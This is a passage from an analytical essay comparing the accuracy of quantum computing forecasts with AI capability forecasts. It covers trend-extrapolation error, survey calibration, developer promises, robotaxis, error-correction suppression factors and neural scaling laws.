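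The forecaster must also estimate the trend from m past yearly changes. The average of those changes has a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ, and therefore the variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose a forecaster has six yearly changes, from seven years of data, and predicts ten years ahead. The part in brackets is 10 + 100/6, or 26.7, compared with 10 if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The error band is therefore wider by a factor of √(26.7/10), or about 1.6. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same six changes, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), or 5/3. The band is then about 2.1 times as wide as it would be if both the trend and K were known.

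In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year typically has yearly shocks of about 10% too, so K is about one year of progress. If we ignore the uncertainty in K, the typical error in dating a milestone is about one year when the milestone is one year away and about five years (√26.7) when it is ten years away. If the trend were known, the ten-year error would be about three years.

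By that standard, D-Wave's slip of more than six years on a target less than two years away is far too large to be ordinary noise, and so is Rigetti's. The ARDA panel's slip of 9 to 13 years on its ten-year goal is less surprising, at about two to two and a half times the typical error. The comparison is loose because these were hardware targets, not cost forecasts. But random shocks should also produce early arrivals about as often as late ones, and hardly any of the quantum targets were met early.

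Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from past data for 53 technologies, and it worked well once they allowed for runs of good or bad years. They had left out 13 others whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity. The model therefore describes technologies that have already started to improve, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that a new technology will be one of them.

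It also shows how much too narrow Sevilla and Riedel's interval is because it leaves out future shocks. With 13 years of data and a 30-year forecast, the trend term is 30²/13, or about 69, and the omitted term for future shocks is 30. Including it would make the band about 20% wider, so the shortage of data is still the larger problem.

Using a second method may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production, and their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Sevilla and Riedel's trend and the Sandia benchmark could both be wrong for the same reason, even though their dates agree.

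### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the power of explosives, and measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one jump of more than a century that clearly departed from a well-established pattern. The first nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per weight of explosive.

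The chance of such a jump in any one year is much lower, because many of these trends cover centuries. They averaged 0.001 jumps per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade. Even that is probably too high for an ordinary trend, since the researchers chose cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, a similar share.

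Sevilla and Riedel took the 1% yearly rate as a rough guide to how often their own model might fail, but it is too low for that. A jump of ten years' progress would ruin most forecasts, and 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of that size, although not all were clear departures from the trend. Progress can also speed up and stay fast. After a new superconductor was discovered in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41. Quantum computing could speed up similarly once error correction works well, and the 1% rate doesn't measure that risk.

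Resource estimates for breaking RSA-2048 have fallen more smoothly than headlines suggest. They fell fiftyfold between 2012 and 2019. The next twentyfold cut took six years, when at the earlier rate it would have taken a little over five. A further tenfold cut followed within nine months, using different assumptions about the hardware. That was about four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, which is fast but well short of a ten-year jump.

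### A typical case or an outlier

Quantum predictions have succeeded about as often as those for other technologies. Under the rule that allows an error of up to 30% of the forecast's length, 8 of the 23 clearly succeeded. Three more are debatable: IonQ's algorithmic qubits and the National Academies committee's two expectations for the "early 2020s". The success rate is therefore between 35% and 48%, close to the 37% to 39% in the studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues. Six of the eight clear successes were IBM's, and without IBM's predictions the rate falls to between 13% and 33%.

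The direction of the errors is more unusual. Other technology forecasts have been too optimistic in some cases and too pessimistic in others, and recent energy forecasts have mostly been too pessimistic. But most of those energy technologies were already on sale and improving. Quantum computing looks unusual compared with solar panels, but fairly typical of complicated hardware that nobody has yet built at the promised scale.

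## The record of AI forecasts under the same tests

AI researchers were predicting when machines would reach human level decades before the first quantum computing roadmaps, and their early predictions were too optimistic in much the same way. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that intelligent machines would bring about "an explosive development in science" around 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first estimate.

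Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts and concluded that people often exaggerate this early hype. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he said that people would keep an advantage in many jobs. The most extreme quotation, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicts human-level AI in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 magazine article that also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald". Minsky denied having said it. He did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was still far too soon.

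A 1972 survey is a fairer sample because it includes people who are rarely quoted. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early but much more cautious than Good's forecast.

### Developers' dated promises

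Recent AI promises cover months or a few years instead of decades, so we can already score several. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on track for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). Altman said at the time that OpenAI might "totally fail" to reach this target.

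OpenAI met the first date. Its *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

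This fits the definition of an intern, since interns also need supervision. But "intern" is a vague term, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged the result by its own metrics. A scorer who required fewer interventions could have chosen a later date for meeting the target. The next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, looks harder because high-level planning still makes up very little of what the agents write.

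Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more precise prediction in March 2025, recorded in the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Without specifying whose code he meant, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

If the prediction was about Anthropic alone, it missed. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an essay from about seven months later, estimates that AI wrote roughly half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share might have been close to 90% if it included every throwaway script, but few people would have understood Amodei that way. The essay treats the prediction as a 65% chance of success within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42.

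The prediction missed by much more if it was about programmers in general. Developers at more than 500 organisations reported that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code in early 2026, in the survey behind DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. By comparison, AI wrote 50% of Google's new code in autumn 2025 and 75% by spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

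Estimates varied even within Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company put the share of its code written by AI at 70% to 90% overall, while Boris Cherny, who leads its coding tool, said "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported a share of more than 80% of merged code for May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Amodei's forecast was therefore about eight months off, or a little more, but it was far closer than a forecast of little change would have been, since the share had risen more than tenfold.

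Amodei made a better-formed but less quoted forecast in the same interview. He gave a 70% or 80% chance that within two to four years, AI models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The four years end in March 2029. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the underlying technology had advanced about as expected, "plus or minus a year or two". We can't check this claim without a list of what he expected, and a two-year error would be large for a forecast of two to four years.

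### Self-driving cars

Promises about self-driving cars look most like the quantum roadmaps. Al-Sibai recalls that in 2019 Elon Musk was "very confident" that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the streets by 2020. In October 2025 Musk promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year, and a month later he cut the number to about 60. Electrek counted about 30, still with safety monitors inside.

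Hudson Labs (2026) has collected 151 of Musk's public predictions about Tesla since February 2019, a sample that isn't limited to famous failures. The first, that full self-driving would be "feature-complete" in 2019, also failed. Wayt (2025) found in *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* that Musk's companies were also about to miss high-profile deadlines for robots and AI models.

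Another company did deliver driverless taxis. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month.

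The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. Many readers thought the list very pessimistic. Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic.

Most of Brooks's dates are "no earlier than" dates, which makes this record easier to achieve than it sounds. Such a forecast fails only if the event comes early, so it succeeds even if the technology never arrives. The list is a good test of whether Brooks was too pessimistic, and at least one entry looks wrong. Brooks said that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo's customers can already choose where to start and finish within its service areas, though they may have to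 walk a short distance.

Brooks defends his prediction by arguing that Waymo's cars aren't really driverless, because remote staff can give a car instructions when it can't handle a situation and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. But in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks agrees to count services like Waymo's towards another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. If Waymo counts there, it should also count for the 2032 prediction, which would mean that prediction failed years early.

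### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, which also ran the study of sudden jumps in technology, has asked researchers with papers at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a second version of the question, it asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the dates by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance.

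| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers differ by at least 69 years in every survey, so a single date from these surveys is weak evidence. Changes between surveys are more informative because the wording stayed the same. The date for the question about every task barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the next year, just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The quantum panel's date has hardly moved since 2022.

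The surveys also asked about 32 specific milestones. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with what AI had achieved by 2023. The 2016 medians looked impressive, since six milestones had come earlier than expected, six were late, and researchers had named the right year for AI writing a good high-school history essay. The 2022 medians looked much worse, with nine milestones early and none late. One of the nine was poker, which researchers in 2022 predicted for 2027 even though a program had beaten top professionals in 2019.

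Part of that contrast comes from scoring the forecasts too soon. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have counted as late when Alexander checked in 2023. A fairer test uses the uncertainty researchers gave around each date. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which researchers gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever be expected to arrive that early. The eight were not independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine early arrivals, but this is still a serious failure of calibration.

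The researchers were also poor at judging which tasks AI would master first. The correlation between the order they predicted and the actual order was about 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys they gave Angry Birds, a mobile game about knocking down structures, one of the earliest dates, but AI still had not mastered it in 2023.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a length of time that sounded right for a hard problem, whatever the year. If so, predicted dates should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but the median shift was three years. The 2016 survey may have looked accurate mainly because "about seven years" was a good guess for language tasks at the time. By 2022 the right answer was a few months, so guesses of five or ten years were far too long.

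### Mathematics from school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The largest errors in the surveys and tournaments concern mathematics. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters compete for prizes by predicting scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to what they had expected three years later.

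The same forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of exam questions, though by less. They slightly overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering, so they weren't simply pessimistic about AI. They missed a jump in one kind of ability, even though they could earn money for accurate answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasters estimated the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students. The average estimate was 2.3% among superforecasters and 8.6% among experts. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores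 are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued about AI progress for years, did only a little better. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at about 8%, while Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, put it above 16%. Even Yudkowsky's forecast could score as badly as 0.71.

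The table sets the main forecasts beside the outcomes. For the surveys, the expected date is the median.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half of MATH | Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | 2025 | June 2022 |
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold | Experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | AI researchers, 2016 | 2051 | November 2025 |
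| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | AI researchers, 2022 | 2027 | November 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | AI researchers, 2016 | 2066 | 2026 at the latest |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | AI researchers, 2022 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted this milestone 26 years too late. Alexander could not have counted that error in 2023 because the milestone had not yet been reached. The 2016 survey looked so good then because its early and late errors were balanced, but they no longer are.

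The last milestone in the table was reached on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. A scorer could still object that the survey asked for a system that proves such theorems routinely and autonomously, whereas Alpöge guided Claude's approach. But even by that standard, a forecast of 2066 would be accurate only if mathematicians remained necessary for another forty years.

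The closest earlier forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, which began surveying a panel of several hundred experts in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. That forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or a respectable 0.16.

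The score doesn't show how much sooner the event happened than the panel expected. If the 60% reflects the same chance each year until 2040, it implies only about an 8% chance by November 2026. A forecast with a distant deadline can earn a good Brier score for an event that surprised nearly everyone, so it needs a separate check on timing. The resolution criterion also matters, because a question about whether the prize had been awarded would still be open. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a proof is published before awarding the prize.

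Forecasters also seem to have more trouble with AI than with other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis in which Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple statistical baseline. The forecasts beat the baseline by 1.25 points on Metaculus's scoring scale across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

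### METR's trend and the AI 2027 scenario

Extending a measured trend has worked better than asking people for dates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had recently been growing faster.

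We can treat the long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, as a forecast. Anthropic's review of the evidence gives a time horizon of about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. Doubling every seven months would have produced 1.5 × 2^(12/7), or about 5 hours, while doubling every four months gives 1.5 × 2³, or 12 hours. The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of 2.4, and the models reached 12 hours about nine months sooner than it implied.

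A nine-month error is small next to the 26-year error for the Putnam. But the forecast, like Sevilla and Riedel's, depended on which past period the forecaster extrapolated from. The growth rate also depends on the endpoints chosen. Measured from Claude Opus 3, which managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, task length grew 180-fold in two years, doubling every 3.2 months.

The trend is also becoming harder to score. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Before anyone can check the next few doublings, someone has to write longer tasks and pay people to do them, whereas engineers who build a larger quantum chip can count its qubits.

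*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025, went beyond extrapolation. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superhuman ability by the end of that year. It includes enough numbers to check. For example, it has models solving 85% of a standard set of software problems by mid-2025, when the best model actually solved about 75%.

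In early 2026 Kokotajlo and a co-author, Eli Lifland, graded the predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If everything continued at that rate, the 32 months from publication to December 2027 would stretch to 32/0.65, or 49 months, moving the ending to about May 2029. The scenario was never a median forecast, since several of its authors expected things to take longer. Even so, it is one of the few detailed forecasts of AI capabilities in this period that overestimated the pace of progress, and it did so by much less than the surveys underestimated it.

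### Biological anchors and the falling price of a given ability

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy resembles a resource estimate for Shor's algorithm. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her guesses at how much computation the training would take on "biological anchors", such as the computation performed by a human brain while growing up, or by all the brains in evolutionary history. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Her median date was around 2050.

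That date is still far off, but we can already check one of the forecast's inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Later measurements for language models put the halving time at about eight months. Over the six years since 2020, halving every two and a half years would cut the requirement about fivefold, while halving every eight months would cut it about 500-fold.

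On the blog Astral Codex Ten, where he reviewed what went wrong, Alexander blames this one parameter and thinks the rest of the model was more or less right. A commenter there suggests instead that social pressure had settled the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the algorithms had pointed to an alarmingly early date. As evidence, the commenter notes that Cotra's 2022 revision, which moved the median to about 2040, listed around five reasons for the earlier date and credited them mostly to thinking and conversation, not to events.

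Alexander replies that only one study of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, so Cotra had little freedom. This is mostly convincing. The study found a halving time of about 16 months for image recognition, and Cotra chose a slower rate, which leaves some room for the commenter's suspicion. But even a 16-month halving time would have given only a 23-fold reduction over six years, so most of the error came from a lack of data.

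Forecasters of code-breaking made the same mistake when they extended the hardware trend but treated the number of qubits needed as fixed. But a resource estimate for Shor's algorithm comes with a design showing that a certain number of qubits is enough if the hardware behaves as assumed, so better designs can only lower the estimate. Cotra, by contrast, had no design for a transformative AI, so the anchors could have been too low as easily as too high, and nobody will know until someone builds one.

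### Whether deployment shows the opposite error

Most of the large pessimistic errors concern what an AI can do on a test or in a proof. The largest recent optimistic errors concern robotaxis, which have to work on public streets. Different people made the two kinds of forecast, so the errors may reflect the forecasters' incentives rather than a general tendency to underestimate capabilities and overestimate deployment. Carmakers have the same reasons as quantum companies to name an early date, while surveyed researchers have no product to sell.

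Comparing the same forecasters on different tasks is more informative. The AI researchers of 2016 predicted dates for mathematics that were decades too late, but they also expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 and to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022. Neither had happened when Alexander checked in 2023. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated AI but were too optimistic about how soon renewable electricity would make hydrogen cheaply. So the direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of milestone, even when the forecaster's incentives stay the same.

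However, laundry is as much a problem of capability as of deployment. The difference may be whether a computer can check the result. A program can mark mathematical answers or test code millions of times during training, but nobody can check laundry that way. Angry Birds doesn't fit this explanation, since a computer can score the game. This one exception among the 32 milestones is a reason to treat the explanation as tentative.

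The gap between ability and use is clearest in software, where the same tools can be followed from writing code to finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits, or saved changes. The number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the gains were smaller still in later stages of the work. A forecaster who predicted the rise in commits correctly, but assumed that finished software would grow at the same rate, would have greatly overestimated its growth.

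Utrecht University's earlier study, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found an even wider gap. AI helped write nearly 30% of US programmers' code by the end of 2024 but had raised their productivity by only 3.6%. At Anthropic, where adoption is about as complete as anywhere, engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March, its research staff estimated a fourfold increase in their own output, which Anthropic thinks was also somewhat high.

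Forecasts may not always put deployment too early. Waymo went from five major cities in 2025 to 14 cities by September 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Their share would have to double about every eleven months. Unlike Musk, most of the panelists don't sell cars, so their forecast will be a cleaner test of whether deployment is what forecasters get wrong.

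## Scaling evidence in quantum error correction and in AI

People often trust AI forecasts more than quantum ones because AI developers can train small models, measure how performance improves with size, and predict how a much larger model will do. For most of the years the quantum roadmaps covered, nobody could do the same with logical qubits. Several groups have done so since 2024, so the two fields are now more alike.

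### Why the early quantum trends were uninformative

Raising the code distance by 2 divides the logical error rate by the suppression factor, which is roughly the threshold error rate divided by the physical error rate. When this factor is below 1, larger codes have higher logical error rates than smaller ones.

Aaronson recalls in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* that a two-qubit gate with 50% fidelity would have been impressive in the late 1990s. Fidelity later rose to about 90%, then to 99.5% in 2019, and the best gates reached 99.9% by 2024. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) put the surface code's threshold at about 0.75%. With a gate error of 10%, the suppression factor would have been 0.075, so each increase in distance would have multiplied the logical error rate by about 13, until the logical qubit was no better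 than a coin flip. A fivefold cut in gate error, from 10% to 2%, still left larger codes worse than smaller ones.

Forecasters had a theorem, proved in 1996, that computations of any length become possible once error rates are below some threshold. But they didn't know what the threshold was for a machine they could build. According to the 2010 paper, earlier studies of other codes had put it at 0.001% or lower on grids where qubits interact only with their neighbours. Anyone relying on those studies would have thought gate error rates had to be at least 750 times lower than the surface code requires.

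Getting just below the threshold doesn't help much either. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) simulated surface codes at a physical error rate of 0.5%, with a threshold of 0.7% to 0.8%. Going from distance 3 to distance 17 increased the number of physical qubits from 17 to 577 but cut the logical error rate only about fifteenfold.

Google's experiment of February 2023 was in this region, since the larger code's advantage of about 4% amounts to a suppression factor of only 1.04. Extrapolating from that factor, a logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million would need a distance of 541 and about 585,000 physical qubits. Eighteen months later, Google estimated that the same logical qubit would need 1,457 physical qubits. The hardware had improved only modestly, but a forecast based on the earlier measurement would have been about 400 times too high.

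### The Willow experiment

The later estimate came from Willow, the 105-qubit chip that Google described in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. The team stored a logical qubit in a known state, ran up to 250 cycles of error checks, then measured the qubit to check whether the decoder could recover that state. They repeated this 100,000 times for each duration. They also ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different parts of the chip and averaged the results for each size, so that one good patch of qubits couldn't distort the trend.

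The distance-7 code used 101 qubits, including four that helped remove one kind of error. Its error rate was 0.143% per cycle. The suppression factor of 2.14 implies error rates of about 0.31% at distance 5 and 0.66% at distance 3. The distance-7 logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

This was a test of memory, with no logical operations. A neural network decoded the distance-7 results after the experiment ended, but a real computation requires decoding while it runs. On a separate 72-qubit chip, a faster decoder kept up with a distance-5 code for up to a million cycles, but it raised the error rate from about 0.27% to 0.35% per cycle.

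Google then projected how large a logical qubit would have to be to fail once in a million cycles. The error rate has to fall from 0.00143 to 0.000001, a factor of 1,430. Each step divides it by 2.14, so the number of steps is

log(1,430) / log(2.14) = 9.5

which rounds up to 10. Ten steps of 2 take the distance from 7 to 27, which requires 1,457 physical qubits.

The number of qubits required is fairly sensitive to the suppression factor. With Google's second decoder, the factor was 2.04 and the distance-7 error rate was 0.171%, which gives distance 29 and 1,681 qubits. If the factor fell to 1.8 on a larger chip, 2,177 qubits would be needed. Errors of this size are tolerable in a forecast. The larger risk is that the factor doesn't stay constant over ten steps, since Google had measured it over only two.

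### What could break the projection

The formula assumes that errors occur independently. Google tested this with repetition codes, which correct only one type of error but can reach much higher distances on the same chip. The error rate fell steadily up to about distance 15, then levelled off at around one in 10¹⁰. In 5.5 hours, six bursts of errors each hit about 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the team did not know why. A floor at that level wouldn't prevent a logical qubit with a one-in-a-million error rate, but it would rule out the longest computations.

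A second problem appeared in November 2026, when *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* reported a different test that Google ran on Willow. The test measures protection against errors that persist in one place over many cycles, which matter when logical qubits interact. On the largest patch, the logical error rate at first halved with each added cycle, but after about ten cycles the improvement slowed to around 9% per cycle. Extending the early trend to 60 cycles would have predicted an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸, while the curve fitted to the full data gives about 10⁻⁵.

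The team traced this to qubits that heat up into a higher energy level, where they disrupt neighbouring checks for several cycles. Willow's clean-up routine removed qubits from a lower unwanted level, but not reliably from this one. A redesigned circuit reduced the error rate at 60 cycles about a hundredfold, to 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ or less, where bursts from ionising radiation became the limit. The break in the trend was largely fixable, but a ten-cycle experiment could not have revealed it. According to the paper, logical operations work best with slightly more cycles than the code distance, so a distance-27 code would run well past the point where the trend bent.

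### Later results on other machines

The strongest new evidence comes from Quantinuum's Helios. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a suppression factor of 12 for colour codes, an alternative to the surface code. At distance 7, the error rate was 0.0005% per cycle, though this rests on three failures in 29,000 runs. Increasing the distance to 9 should bring the rate below one in a million, though only just at the pessimistic ends of the error bars. Testing this would take about 121 physical qubits, and Helios has 98, so it has to wait for a bigger machine. Errors more than one cycle apart showed no significant correlation. However, Helios is much slower than Willow, with cycles that seem to take milliseconds instead of about one microsecond.

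*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (Kan, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker suppression on IBM's Nighthawk r2. The team enlarged the code in one direction only, which improves protection against one type of error but not the other. The larger code's advantage also shrank in runs of up to 150 cycles. Results depended heavily on which part of the chip was used. The same small code failed 3.4% of the time after five cycles on the best part and 17.2% on the worst.

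| Machine | Distances | Lowest error per cycle | Suppression factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | 3, 5 | 2.9% | 1.04 |
| Google Willow, 2024 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.143% | 2.14 |
| IBM Nighthawk r2, 2026 | 3 to 6, one direction | 0.22% | 1.68 to 1.85 |
| Quantinuum Helios, 2026 | 3, 5, 7 | 0.0005% | 12 |

The neutral-atom machine described earlier had the same factor as Willow. Counting it, three quite different technologies now show the predicted behaviour, so the scaling is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory's chip.

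### From a logical qubit to a useful machine

In *Scalable logical qubits*, Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) expect the least demanding useful applications to need at least 100 logical qubits with error rates around 10⁻¹⁰. Large chemistry problems and code-breaking would need more than 1,000, with error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or better. At Willow's suppression factor, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ requires a code distance of 51, or 5,201 physical qubits per logical qubit, so 100 logical qubits would require about 520,000 physical qubits. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ requires a code distance of 81, so 1,000 logical qubits would require about 13 million physical qubits.

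Better gates would shrink these numbers quickly. If Google halved the physical error rate, then by the formula distance 27 would be enough for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, and each logical qubit would again need 1,457 physical qubits. The real gain would probably be smaller. When Google deliberately added errors to Willow, the exponent relating the logical error rate to the physical one was only about 80% of its ideal value, which the team attributes to correlated errors.

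A useful machine also has to compute, and logical operations lag behind memory. In *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) entangled two distance-3 logical qubits by splitting a larger code in two. The fidelity after error correction was at least 53%, just above the 50% needed to prove entanglement, even after they discarded the more than four fifths of runs in which a qubit had left its two working levels. Helios did better with simple logical gates, which failed about 0.007% of the time at distance 5. Universal computation also needs magic states. In October, Rosenfeld and Gidney (2026) announced in *Bringing the magic* that cultivation, the method of making them that Gidney's resource estimate relies on, works on Google's hardware.

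Discarding runs can make a result look much closer to useful than it is. In 2024 Microsoft and Quantinuum reported logical error rates up to 800 times lower than physical ones. Gidney pointed out in a comment on Aaronson's post that this figure came from discarding runs with detected errors and mostly reflected the first round. For a program with a million rounds, only the error per additional round matters, and Gidney read that from the paper's graph as about 0.45% for physical qubits and 0.4% for logical ones.

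### Neural scaling laws

AI's scaling laws describe how well a language model predicts text. Its loss is a measure of surprise: the lower the probability it gave to the words that actually came next, the higher the loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls along smooth curves as developers add parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), training data or computation. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

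L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by the model and the data being finite. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

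A DeepMind team used the scaling law to show that developers had been building models too big for their data. The company's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss was 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. With roughly the same computation, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss was 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test the team ran.

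For ten times the computation, Kaplan's team had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's team corrected this in 2022, recommending raising both about threefold. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann's fit, got different constants, and found the published error bars implausibly narrow. A smooth curve can therefore be real even when the numbers taken from it are unreliable.

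Scaling also yields much smaller returns in AI than in error correction. Halving the model-size penalty takes 2^(1/0.34), or nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 12 times as much data. Doing both takes around 90 times the computation. On Willow, halving the logical error rate requires going from distance 7 to distance 9, which takes only 1.7 times as many physical qubits. AI developers have to keep multiplying their budgets to make progress through scaling, so forecasting that progress partly means forecasting spending.

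### Reinforcement and computing at answer time

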